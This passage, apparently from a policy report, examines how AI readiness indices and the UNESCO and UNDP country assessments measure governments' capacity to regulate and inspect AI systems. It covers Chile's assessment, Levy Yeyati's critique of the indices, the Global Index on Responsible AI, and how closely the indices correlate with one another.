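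Foresight also found that officials spoke more openly when it gathered them in a group and asked about their AI work "without framing it as an evaluation". Some of what they said may have been inaccurate. In its heading for this lesson, Foresight wrote that policymakers are eager to share how they use AI "even if they are not!" An official describing a project in front of colleagues from other ministries has good reason to make it sound more advanced than it is. UNESCO's questionnaire provides some protection by asking for links to documents, but these have the same limits as in the Oxford Insights index.

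Governments have influence over the finished reports too. UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) describes itself as a joint effort by Cambodia and UNESCO. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications designed and printed it, and it carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily UNESCO's. Egypt's communications ministry held a launch for its report while the text was "not yet public", according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Egypt used the report's recommendations in its new AI strategy, so for a time outsiders could read the strategy but not the assessment behind it.

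UNESCO's answer to concerns about co-authorship is that the consultants are independent, that people outside government take part, and that it publishes the reports and had them reviewed by peers at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. Co-authorship has not prevented criticism of laws and institutions in general. Chile's report lists many faults in the country's data protection law, and Bangladesh's bluntly criticizes what its universities teach. But co-authorship may still discourage a team from writing that a named regulator employs nobody who understands the systems it supervises.

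### What the questionnaire asks about oversight

Only a small part of the questionnaire concerns a government's ability to check AI systems. These are the most relevant questions:

| Subject | What UNESCO wants to know | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible bodies | Which ministries are responsible for AI governance, and who is on their teams? | Description |
| Regulators' powers | Can regulators or courts request information about AI systems and their inner workings? | Description |
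| Enforcement | Does the data protection law include enforcement mechanisms and compensation? Is there a data protection authority, and what is its mandate? | Description |
| Checks before use | Does the AI strategy require impact assessments before deployment in certain fields? | Description |
| Procurement | Is there a special approval process for buying AI, or a list of certified vendors? Does certification cover ethics as well as technology? | Description |
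| Government skills | Is there a digital skills programme for the public sector, and must new employees take it? | Description |
| National pool of specialists | How many AI researchers work in universities and public research organisations, per person in the country? What share of employees are data scientists? | Number |

UNESCO considers its method different from other readiness tools because it combines numbers with descriptions, but its questions on oversight are almost entirely descriptive. The legal dimension has only two numerical items, both scores from other organisations' indices, one on cybersecurity and one on open data. All the items on powers, enforcement and procurement require descriptions.

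A description can give much more information than a score. A team could write, for example, that the central bank has four people who can test a credit-scoring model and that two of them are about to leave. But the team is not required to include this. It could answer the question about responsible ministries by naming them and adding a sentence about a committee, and the question would count as answered.

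Of the five parts of oversight capacity, the questionnaire covers legal power best. The question about AI systems' "inner workings" addresses whether a regulator can demand what it needs, and also covers part of the access problem. Staff receive much less attention. The question on government skills comes from a World Bank index of digital government, and a country could answer yes because it teaches new clerks to use a spreadsheet. The figures on specialists cover the whole country and don't show whether any work for its regulators. One of these figures is the number per person of Kaggle grandmasters, who hold the top rank on a website for data science competitions.

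UNESCO asks whether a country's AI strategy sets aside a budget for its own measures, and it asks about the data protection authority's mandate. It does not ask how much a regulator can spend on testing or who can dismiss the head of the data protection authority. No question mentions audits of AI systems by name, and none covers the testing of frontier models.

After almost every question about a law or policy in its questionnaire, UNESCO asks whether anyone has assessed its efficacy. UNESCO does not score the questionnaire, but readers can learn from the answers when nobody has checked whether a law works. Adding this question would improve most indices.

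### Chile's assessment, from question to recommendation

Chile was the first country to complete the process. The World Bank classifies it as high-income, so it is not a developing country in the sense used here, but UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) lets readers trace a single question through to a recommendation.

UNESCO asks, for example, whether a country has laws or policies on buying AI systems. In Chile, no law covers this, but in December 2022 the state purchasing agency, ChileCompra, issued standard terms for tenders on algorithms and AI, which warn officials about risks such as bias and misuse of personal data. Answers to follow-up questions showed that nobody had evaluated the terms, which were still new. Ministries needed no special approval to acquire an AI system, and Chile had no certification scheme or official list of vendors. The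 matching recommendation is to promote ethical principles for AI through purchasing regulations and standards.

The report clearly connects question, answer and recommendation, and a Chilean official would know where to start. But it is inconsistent about what already existed. The executive summary credits Chile with a "robust body" of instruments in several areas, including public procurement, while the foreword lists rules for government procurement of AI among those that do not yet exist. The AI policy section mentions a "binding norm" on procurement, but the procurement section calls the same document a guideline. An index with a scale of 0, 1 and 2 would have required assessors to settle on one score, whereas a long written report can include all these descriptions, and a minister can quote whichever is most convenient.

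The answers on data protection are more informative because they explain the cause of the problem. Chile's law dated from 1999 and had weak procedures and low penalties. Only four of about sixty proposed amendments had passed. The Council for Transparency supervised public bodies, while responsibility for everyone else was divided among other organisations. A bill to create a single data protection agency was in its final stages in Congress, so the report recommends treating it as urgent. Experts also named the four-year presidential cycle, slow lawmaking and "substantial knowledge gaps" among officials as obstacles to regulating AI. A score for whether a data protection law exists would show none of this.

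The government used the results. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister, presented an updated national AI policy in 2024 and said that it incorporated the findings, according to UNESCO. The government also presented a bill that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It is hard to know how much of this the assessment caused, because the ministry had planned to update its policy anyway and members of Congress had already introduced a different AI bill in April 2023. The assessment probably influenced the content of the policy more than the decision to write one. Still, these changes are better evidence that an assessment is useful than a press release about a country's rank.

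Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, published a draft AI policy soon after its UNESCO assessment. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the official in charge of information technology, said that the draft tackled risks raised in the assessment, according to The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*. Wasif, however, finds the link between the assessment's recommendations and the policy unclear. For example, the assessment emphasised AI that works in Bangla, but the draft mentions this without a plan to achieve it. The draft also relies on a coordinating agency that was not yet operating when Wasif wrote in January 2026.

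After the assessment, in June 2026, UNESCO and the government ran a three-day course in Dhaka for senior civil servants, procurement staff and ministries' technology officers. Bangla Outlook's *Bangladesh strengthens civil service capacity for ethical AI governance* (2026) connects the course with the assessment's findings. Including procurement staff makes sense because they decide which systems the state buys. In three days they could learn to ask vendors better questions, but not how to test the answers.

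### Coverage, comparison and ageing

UNESCO has started far more assessments than it has finished. It was working with more than fifty countries when Chile's report came out and over 70 by November 2025. AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported in May that Kazakhstan had joined that year. Before India's report appeared in February 2026, UNESCO's Eunsong Kim said that ten countries had completed their assessments and 72 others were still in progress, according to The Mainstream, which means about one assessment in eight had produced a report.

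Many of these assessments depend on donors. UNESCO reports that projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, projects funded by Japan cover 24, and a European Commission project covers 18, for a total of 57 if no country appears twice. A government that wants an assessment may therefore have to wait for funding. Budgets also affect how thorough an assessment is, because a consultant responsible for several countries cannot spend as long in each.

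Comparing countries is difficult, partly by design. UNESCO does not aim to rank countries, according to its manual, and it lets teams use local data when an international dataset leaves their country out, even if the figures are not fully comparable. This helps a minister, for whom a local figure is better than none, but it is less helpful to a development bank deciding which five of thirty countries should receive funding to train inspectors.

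UNESCO's manual allows countries to be compared on specific topics so that they can learn from one another, and the project funded by the McGovern Foundation includes a synthesis of the completed assessments. The project also includes "refining the methodology", so the 2023 questionnaire may change. One modest revision would be to ask every team for the number of technical staff in post and the number of systems examined, which would also be the most useful figures in submissions to Oxford Insights. Readers could then compare countries on these figures without a published ranking.

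The reports also go out of date. Chile's came out in 2023 but used a cybersecurity ranking and a research spending figure from 2020, and within a year the government had replaced the AI policy the report described. UNESCO anticipated this and designed the process so that governments can repeat it. But a second assessment needs new funding and renewed consent, and many countries are still waiting for their first report.

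### UNDP's assessments and the argument for reading readiness backwards

UNDP, the UN's development agency, has an instrument similar to UNESCO's, called the AI Landscape Assessment. UNDP describes it as a practical baseline assessment that relies on desk research, interviews and workshops where local participants check the findings. Governments are again partners in the work. Mongolia's government, for example, conducted its assessment jointly with UNDP, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025).

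UNESCO's and UNDP's assessments differ mainly in emphasis. UNESCO starts from an agreement on ethics, and UNDP from a government's development plans. UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024), on Montenegro, has three pillars: the government as a user of AI, the government as an enabler of AI in the rest of the country, and ethical AI. The first two concern adoption, so oversight has to fit mostly within the third. The two approaches are still compatible, and the agencies worked together on UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

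On 6 July 2026 UNDP published *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, a study of what its assessments had in common. The study draws on 26 assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. It looks for patterns in how AI moves through public systems, markets and institutions, and has no ranking, combined scores or country-by-country review.

Their main finding is that AI often arrives before a country has finished preparing for it, through procurement, vendors' platforms, infrastructure choices, sector-specific programmes and existing digital public systems. A government in this position cannot treat readiness only as preparation. UNDP proposes using it as a diagnostic tool to identify which conditions currently hold everything else back, where risks and dependencies are forming, and which abilities the state needs to steer AI towards public benefit.

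Suppose a health ministry buys an ordinary hospital records system. A year later, the supplier adds a feature that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and clinics start giving those patients later slots. The clinics now use AI, though nobody at the ministry decided to adopt it. An assessor who began with the national AI strategy might never find this system, and would recommend a better strategy or more computing power.

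Reading backwards means starting from the system in use. The assessor would ask who at the ministry knows that the feature exists, whether the contract lets the ministry inspect it, who holds the patients' data, and what it would cost to change supplier. If the contract gives the ministry no right to inspect the software, that is the binding condition, and a new data centre would not change it. In a case like this, unmanaged adoption is a bigger problem than slow adoption, so the ministry needs a better contract and somebody able to use the rights it contains.

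UNESCO's questionnaire asks whether the country has an approval process for buying AI systems, which helps only if officials recognise when they are buying one. It also asks about regulators' legal power to request information, but not about the rights that ministries secure in their own contracts. For a developing country that buys most of its AI from abroad, contracts may be a more practical way to get information, because a foreign supplier that ignores a regulator still has a financial reason to honour its contract.

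Preparation still matters in UNDP's argument, which says that readiness is "no longer only about preparation". Chile's data protection law shows how long a legal reform can take, and a government that waits for harm before it starts drafting will be years late. An index could adopt part of UNDP's idea by counting the AI systems a government runs and how many of them have been tested. But few governments keep a list of their systems and tests, and a desk researcher cannot compile one from outside.

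The 26 countries are those where governments wanted an assessment and UNDP's priorities favoured one, and UNDP does not present them as a representative sample. The patterns therefore show how AI can enter a state unnoticed, but not how often this happens in developing countries. The study does not go through the countries one by one, so a reader who doubts a pattern has to look for it in the separate national reports.

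Like Oxford Insights, UNDP has an interest in the outcome of its assessments. It calls them an entry point for deeper work and support with implementation. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* describes an initiative with more than 60 projects in over 40 countries. The projects include national AI strategies, support for governance and further assessments. An agency that runs these programmes is likely to find that a country needs them. It may well be right, but a government should ask for the evidence behind each recommendation before agreeing to another project.

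## The case that indices reward documents over working institutions

A consultant can draft a national AI strategy in a few months, while building a team that can test the software a hospital buys takes years. A desk researcher abroad will usually see only the strategy. Critics of readiness indices think this distorts both the scores and the behaviour of governments that care about them. A government with little money might publish another document to improve its rank when hiring an inspector would do more good.

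The weights in the Oxford Insights index make it plausible that indices reward documents over working institutions. Morocco could climb 15 places just by matching Egypt's score for Policy Capacity. To gain as much from AI Infrastructure, it would have to raise that score by about 31 points, which would take a lot of computing power and cost much more than producing documents.

Some of the index's findings also suggest that governments promise more than they carry out. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only Namibia had published ethical principles for AI by 2025, and nine of the 13 countries that promised to monitor risks gave no detailed method. Iida and colleagues report that many countries lack dedicated funding for AI. They also note that Türkiye ranks 53rd in the world and second in its region, though it has not fulfilled commitments from a national strategy several years old. Its rank may owe more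 to its strong digital foundations than to the strategy, so this case doesn't prove that publishing the strategy raised its score.

### Levy Yeyati's five structural problems

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato di Tella in Buenos Aires, makes the fullest version of the criticism. In *Are we ready for AI?* (2025), he compares seven indices and finds five structural problems, which he thinks explain why the indices so often disagree.

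Levy Yeyati's first objection is that the indices' definitions are unclear. Some index makers focus on research breakthroughs, others on what a ministry could deploy soon, and others on whether workers could cope with losing their jobs. He separates readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt to its effects. For a country's institutions, he associates readiness with having a strategy and a data law, and preparedness with regulation and enforcement. Most indices mix the two, so a reader can't tell whether a good score reflects a law or its enforcement.

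Index makers also miss things because they tend to measure what is easy to measure. Levy Yeyati cites Kenya's mobile money and Brazil's community health technology, which grew without large research budgets and barely register in the indices. He adds that countries with good statistics and documents in English look more ready than those that publish in Spanish or Portuguese.

Time lags make this worse. A ranking published in 2024 may use data from 2022, and one published a year later may use data from 2023, which makes the two hard to compare directly.

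The fourth problem is that the indices use one framework for every country. Where most people go online by phone, useful AI may have to work on a weak connection or none at all. If a developer builds such a tool for rural clinics, the country gets no credit for innovation and still loses points for poor infrastructure.

Levy Yeyati argues that every index contains political assumptions about what good AI policy looks like. Because a high rank brings attention and money, governments begin to "invest for the index", spending on what it counts even if their citizens need something else.

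For oversight, the blind spots are the most serious of these problems, since they can hide whether a regulator is able to test a credit-scoring model for bias. Disagreement between the indices is mainly a problem for readers who treat the rankings as interchangeable, because indices that measure different things should produce different results. Using a single framework for every country is easier to defend for oversight than for adoption. A clinic in rural Mali may need different AI from a hospital in Norway, but both countries need someone who can test a credit-scoring model for bias.

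Levy Yeyati thinks these problems particularly disadvantage Latin America and the Caribbean, and he attributes much of the region's weak performance to poor measurement. After he adjusts for income per person, the region still scores about 9 points lower than others in the Oxford Insights index and 6 points lower in the IMF's. But the gap is largest, at about 13 points, in the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose makers recruited a researcher in every country. Those researchers could read local documents, so language is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Levy Yeyati also accepts that the region trails the global average on every index.

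He also complains that Brazil and Chile get little recognition for their work on ethics and rights, but that now varies by index. In the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, Brazil ranks 11th and Chile 14th out of 135 countries, both ahead of the United States.

### How good is the evidence that governments chase ranks?

Governments notice their ranks. A columnist in The Pioneer observes that governments cite them in speeches and ministries use them in strategy documents. The evidence is much weaker for the more serious claim that a government has changed its AI policy to improve its rank.

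Levy Yeyati's best example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy for data and AI includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. The 2025 Oxford Insights index ranks it 15th. This shows that a government can make rank an official target, but not that its reforms were empty. Saudi Arabia also launched HUMAIN, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund, to build everything from data centres to AI models. The United Arab Emirates set up prominent AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, and Levy Yeyati writes that it did so, "among other reasons", to rise in innovation rankings. Both countries are rich, so they could afford inspectors as well as a strategy.

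The example that best fits this criticism comes from a footnote by Levy Yeyati, who writes that several Latin American countries have published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indices such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he doesn't name the countries or cite an official who admitted the motive. A government might also publish in English to attract investors or donors.

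*Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, replaces political distortion with "misalignment with systemic transformation" as the fifth problem, and says only that the problems "might incentivize" countries to invest for the index. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because none of Levy Yeyati's examples documents a developing country changing its AI policy to improve its rank.

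### What older rankings did to governments

Rankings in other fields have a longer history, and researchers have studied their effects more closely. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons call such rankings "global performance indicators", meaning regular public ratings that compare states and put pressure on them. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they examined the United States' annual report on human trafficking, which grades other governments, and found that monitoring and harsh grades made governments more likely to criminalize trafficking.

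This is good evidence that ratings can lead governments to pass laws. But both critics and supporters of AI indices would expect a government to respond to a bad grade that way, so the evidence doesn't settle their disagreement. The trafficking report also has American sanctions behind it, while a government that falls in an AI index risks only embarrassment.

The closest parallel is Doing Business, the World Bank's former ranking of how easy countries made it to run a company. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to improve their position. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, publicly set a goal of reaching the top 50, and India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of these reforms probably helped companies, since a simpler form is easier to fill in even if the government changed it to improve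 its ranking.

But the ranking was a poor guide to what companies experienced. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the ranking's estimates of how long legal procedures should take with what managers reported in the World Bank's own surveys. For tasks such as getting a construction permit, the estimates did not predict managers' experience even modestly well. Where enforcement is weak, they argue, written rules become the starting point for deals between firms and officials. Under an AI law, a ministry might similarly require an impact assessment for every system and then accept a two-page form from any supplier it likes.

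The World Bank suspended its Doing Business index in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and abolished it in September 2021 after an outside law firm reported that the Bank's leaders had put pressure on staff over China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, the most prominent of the officials involved, disputed the findings. No one has made a similar accusation against the makers of an AI index, but the affair shows that once a rank is valuable, governments have a reason to try to influence the people who produce it. Oxford Insights should consider this risk now that it accepts evidence from governments.

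Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, scores a country's written rules separately from its public services and from how both work in practice. In the first edition, countries tended to do better on rules than on services. AI indices could score these separately too.

*Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, explains why such gaps can last for decades. It describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which a weak state copies the form of a successful state's institutions without their function, much as harmless snakes evolve to look like venomous ones. Because donors and outside assessors judge the form, the state receives the money and approval it would have received for performing well, and is no longer under pressure to improve.

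Suppose a government sets up an AI ethics council modelled on a European one, with eminent members, a website and an annual conference, but no engineers and no power to demand access to a model. An assessor records that the country has an oversight body, a donor pays for the next conference, and the minister can truthfully say that the country meets international standards. To found a real inspection unit, the minister would now have to admit that the council doesn't inspect anything. If this is common, documents may delay working institutions as well as fail to produce them.

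### The Adaptive AI Readiness Index

Levy Yeyati's remedy has two parts. The first is an ordinary composite index that would combine parts of the existing indices into six pillars and let countries compare themselves with one another. The second, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, would not rank countries. The 2026 version of the paper renames this second part a scorecard.

Under this plan, every country would measure universal foundations, such as electricity, skills and the government's ability to implement complex policies. Each would then choose modules to match its own goals: innovation, economic growth, social resilience or development. A final part would measure the ability to adapt, including whether officials revise policies when the evidence changes. A government that wanted AI mainly for rural health care might choose the development module, set the weights after consulting doctors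 and patients' groups, and track progress towards its own targets. Regional organisations such as the Inter-American Development Bank would give technical support but would not score countries.

The design removes much of the incentive to chase ranks. Uruguay could close a gap in its digital services without overtaking Estonia, and Levy Yeyati wants to keep the results separate from decisions about loans and aid. Some of the suggested indicators also measure oversight much more directly than the existence of a published strategy does. They include how often independent auditors examine high-risk systems, and the share of public AI projects with a report on transparency or bias testing before launch.

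But these indicators belong to the part of the framework for countries that want inclusive AI. A government with no auditors could choose the innovation module, count its start-ups and never report that it lacks auditors. Governments would also lead the exercise and have a say in the weights. Making the audit indicators compulsory would partly solve this problem but bring back some of the uniformity that Levy Yeyati wants to avoid. The scorecard is still a proposal with a plan for a pilot, so there are no results to compare with those of existing indices.

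### An index that looks for implementation

The Global Index on Responsible AI already tries to record what governments do as well as what they publish. For the first edition, a researcher in each of 138 countries answered 1,862 questions, 98 on each of 19 subjects such as public procurement, impact assessments and access to remedies (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, 2024).

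The survey covered three pillars. The first is government frameworks, meaning laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. The second is government actions, meaning steps to develop or implement those frameworks, plus other official initiatives. The third is the work of universities, civil society and companies. The makers scored every subject from 0 to 100 on each pillar and averaged the scores within each pillar. They then adjusted each average with a coefficient based on World Bank and Freedom House data, such as ratings of government effectiveness and freedom of expression, and combined the pillars using weights.

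The results for Georgia, published in IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024), suggest what those weights were:

| Pillar | Georgia's score | Likely weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 28.30 | 40% | 11.32 |
| Government actions | 7.93 | 40% | 3.17 |
| Non-state actors | 16.69 | 20% | 3.34 |
| Total | | 100% | 17.83 |

These weights reproduce Georgia's published total, though other weights could also fit a single country's scores. If these weights are right, the index counts actions as much as frameworks, which is a clear improvement on counting documents alone.

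Georgia also shows how a country can lose points for lacking a document. According to IDFI, a Georgian civil society organisation that worked on the index, the country scored 11.03 for responsible AI governance mainly because it had no national AI policy. Yet the National Bank of Georgia had already issued a regulation on the risks of statistical, AI and machine-learning models in finance, which covered five of the nine governance subjects. A borrower refused a loan because of a faulty model would probably get more help from that regulation than from a national vision for AI. But the regulation is also a document, and the score does not show how often the National Bank examines lenders' models.

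Adams and her colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their index does not measure the quality or performance of frameworks or actions, and uses actions as a proxy for whether frameworks work. The national coefficients are a further proxy, about as distant as the IMF's. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency behind a similar index of cybersecurity, offers a model for describing such results. Its *GCIv5 Report FAQs* states that a high score means a country has more of the measures the index counts, and that it is incorrect to call the country more secure.

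The second edition, published in 2026, distinguishes more clearly between having a framework and implementing it. Evidence of implementation can include an institution, a budget, a monitoring system or a consultation. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, researchers found such evidence in 55% of cases where a framework was active. In the Global South the figure was 45%, and 78% of the frameworks there were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

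The gap is wider still in the 39 African countries covered, where governments had implemented only about 20% of frameworks on ethics and sustainability but 66% of those on labour and skills. These percentages are based on fairly small numbers, because the index recorded only 170 African cases across all five of its dimensions. The pattern still makes sense, because a ministry can fulfil a promise about skills by running a training course, while a promise about ethics may require it to question a system that another ministry has bought.

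Nigeria, which has the highest score in Africa at 45.93, fits this pattern. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) reports that the index's makers praised its work on AI literacy, its national training programme and its data protection law, which bans purely automated decisions about people. These are real achievements, and the law gives a regulator rules to enforce. But Nigerian campaigners are still asking for independent oversight of AI systems and more openness about how public bodies use them. The score is therefore little evidence of whether anyone in Nigeria can examine a model.

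The statistical evidence on whether frameworks and actions go together is mixed. In the first edition, Levy Yeyati finds a correlation of 0.74 between the two pillars, so differences in one account for just over half of the variation in the other. Governments with more documents also tended to do more, which seems to count against the critics. But the index's makers had adjusted both pillars with similar data on the quality of government, which may have raised the correlation.

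He also reports a correlation of only 0.29 between governance instruments and governance effectiveness in the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance in up to 40 countries. Instruments therefore account for about 8% of the variation in effectiveness. The sample is small and leaves out most developing countries.

### Why a document can still be worth having

Supporters of the indices can reply that governments often need a strategy or law before they can build working institutions, so counting strategies rewards them for taking the first step. A regulator cannot demand a lender's model without the legal power to do so, and a finance ministry is more likely to pay for new posts if the cabinet has already approved the policy they serve.

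Funding has followed in some cases. According to Iida and colleagues, Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for AI, and Rwanda agreed with the Gates Foundation to establish a centre for expanding the use of AI. These examples show that a government can move from plans to budgets, but both mainly concern adoption, so they don't show that it will spend the money on inspectors.

Some frameworks may also be too new to have been implemented. Between the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of subjects covered by frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South, and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. Nearly half of the Global South's coverage is therefore new, compared with about a quarter of the North's. The researchers stopped collecting evidence in September 2025, and it would be unfair to expect a strategy published that year to have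 produced a working inspectorate by then.

But age is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The index's averages imply that governments in the Global North had implemented very roughly 65% of their frameworks, about 20 percentage points more than those in the Global South. The share of coverage that is new differs between the two groups by about the same amount. Age alone could explain the gap only if governments had implemented nearly all of their older frameworks and almost none of their newer ones. Lack of money and staff, or of any intention to implement the frameworks, must explain some of the rest.

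Some countries also act before they have a policy document. The Global Center on AI Governance counts 71 countries with a framework on AI literacy and 106 with some activity on it, so at least 35 had begun without a framework. This is weaker evidence about inspections, which usually require special legal power, than about teaching people about AI, which does not.

Rankings can also help reformers inside a government. An official who has long asked for an AI testing unit can show the minister that a neighbouring country scores higher. This may get the minister's attention, and the research on trafficking and Doing Business suggests that this kind of pressure works. But the minister will want the score to rise before the next election, and may choose to publish a strategy instead of creating a testing unit if that would raise the score faster. This defence of rankings is therefore stronger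 for indices that give credit for working institutions than for those that rely on documents.

This problem is likely to grow as more governments adopt the same documents, because counting strategies doesn't help distinguish countries once nearly all of them have one. WITSA (2026), an international association of technology industry groups, compared 128 economies and found that they were converging fastest on things a government can buy or legislate, including national strategies and data rules.

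### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

If documents are usually a first step, countries that published a strategy in 2021 should have more technical staff in their regulators, and more completed inspections, than similar countries that published one in 2025 or not at all. If mimicry is more common, countries with older strategies should have about as many of each as countries with newer ones. Researchers would need to compare countries with similar incomes and quality of government, because a well-run state is more likely both to write a strategy and to hire inspectors.

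The Global Index on Responsible AI could provide part of this test. Its second edition recorded 306 new cases in which a framework covered a subject, 203 of them in the Global South. In the third edition, its makers could publish the share of those same cases that show implementation, and count staff, budgets and inspections separately from consultations and training courses. A share that stayed near 45% for several years would support the critics.

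Finding out whether governments adopt reforms to raise their rank requires a different test. Oxford Insights changed what earned points when it replaced its framework in 2025, so researchers could check whether governments then moved faster on the newly scored items than on comparable reforms that earned no points. Cabinet papers that cited an index as the reason for a policy, or a budget request that named a target rank, would be stronger evidence.

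Finally, researchers could use surveys of the people being regulated, as Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett did with managers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) already covers how public servants experience AI in their daily work. Researchers could run a similar survey on oversight, asking lenders, hospitals and software suppliers whether any regulator had examined one of their AI systems in the past year and whether they had to change anything afterwards.

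## Whether the indices agree and hold steady

A simpler way to check an index is to compare it with others, since indices that measure the same thing should rank countries in roughly the same order. A country's rank should also stay about the same from one version of an index to the next unless something in the country has changed. Failing these tests would be a reason to doubt an index, but passing both wouldn't prove that it measures oversight, because several indices can consistently measure the same wrong thing.

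### The other indices in the comparison

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Only the last comes close to measuring oversight, and its indicators describe government in general.

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on governance and evaluates 40 countries with 43 indicators. Its four pillars are AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. It is more relevant to oversight than most indices because it scores instruments and effectiveness separately, but it leaves out about four in five countries.

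*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 release of Stanford's tool of the same name, which combines 42 indicators for 36 countries. Many are totals, such as the number of AI papers or newly funded AI companies. The three policy indicators record whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often its legislators mention AI. Britain's parliament mentioned AI most often in 2023, but a count of mentions doesn't measure whether British regulators tested anything.

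Tortoise Media's Global AI Index covers 83 countries and, by Fattorini and colleagues' count, uses 122 indicators. Its government strategy component comes closest to measuring oversight.

### What a correlation of 0.47 means

Levy Yeyati compares the Oxford Insights, IMF, Stanford and Tortoise indices with one another and with the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, a general measure of digitalisation in 44 countries. The average correlation across the five indices is 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores on two indices rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

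Squaring the correlation of 0.47 gives 0.22, so differences in one index account for about 22% of the variation in another. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, two indices with this correlation will agree about 66% of the time on which of two randomly chosen countries is readier. They would agree 50% of the time by chance.

| Indices compared | Correlation | Pairs of countries in the same order |
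|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 76% |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 | 35% |

When Levy Yeyati adds AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average falls to 0.33, which means the indices agree on about 61% of pairs. The comparisons involving these two indices must therefore average about 0.2. Levy Yeyati repeats both averages in the 2026 version of the paper and concludes that the index makers disagree fundamentally about what readiness is.

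### Why low correlations prove less than they seem to

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that the indices are bad. We shouldn't expect Puerta Pereira's two groups of indices, adoption and governance, to match closely, because a large country can publish many AI papers and protect rights poorly, and a small one can do the reverse. China ranks 2nd of 36 countries in Stanford's tool and 32nd of 138 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, while Estonia ranks 32nd in the first and 6th in the second. The correlation of −0.44 may accurately describe the world.

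Disagreement is more troubling when indices use the same label. Six of the seven have a part on innovation or research, and the average correlation between those parts is 0.58. The average for infrastructure is about 0.64 in Levy Yeyati's tables.

For governance, how far the indices agree depends almost entirely on whether AGILE is included. The governance scores from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Tortoise and the Global Index on Responsible AI correlate with one another at about 0.64 on average, but with AGILE's three governance pillars at only about 0.17. AGILE's effectiveness pillar correlates at 0.16 with the Oxford Insights score for governance and ethics, and at 0.04 with the Global Index on Responsible AI's score for government frameworks. AGILE may measure something the others don't, or its scores may be unreliable. The correlations can't show which, but they give no reason to treat a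 good score for governance documents as a sign of effective governance.

The choice of countries can also lower a correlation. Two indices can easily agree that Germany is readier than Chad but may disagree on whether it is readier than Japan. If two indices had a correlation of 0.80 across the whole world, it would fall to about 0.55 among a group of countries whose scores were half as spread out, even though neither index had become less accurate. This probably affects correlations based on Stanford's 36 countries or AGILE's 40, since most of them are active in AI.

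Small samples also make the correlations imprecise. With 40 countries, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. The correlation of 0.93 between Oxford Insights and the IMF is much more precise because those indices have many more countries in common.

Levy Yeyati warns about differences in coverage and timing, but the study also contains errors. It attributes its Oxford Insights scores to the 2023 edition, with the United States at 87.03 and China ranked 23rd. Statista's *Worldwide government artificial intelligence readiness index* gives the United States 84.8 and ranks China 16th for that year, and China's rank of 23rd matches the 2024 edition.

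Levy Yeyati describes the Global Index on Responsible AI as barely correlated with the other indices, but its score for government frameworks has a correlation of 0.76 with the Oxford Insights governance score and 0.73 with the IMF's. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a weak overall relationship, so the average correlation of 0.33 may be too low.

### What the 0.93 reflects

The 0.93 correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices may partly reflect similar data rather than the accuracy of either index. Both use international statistics on things like internet access, and errors in a shared source would affect both. The same problem affects the 0.73 correlation between the IMF's regulation score and the Global Index on Responsible AI's framework score, because both use ratings of government effectiveness.

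The two indices agree most closely on infrastructure, where their scores have a correlation of 0.92, followed by governance (0.85), human capital (0.78) and innovation (0.75). Infrastructure is relatively easy to measure and has little to do with oversight.

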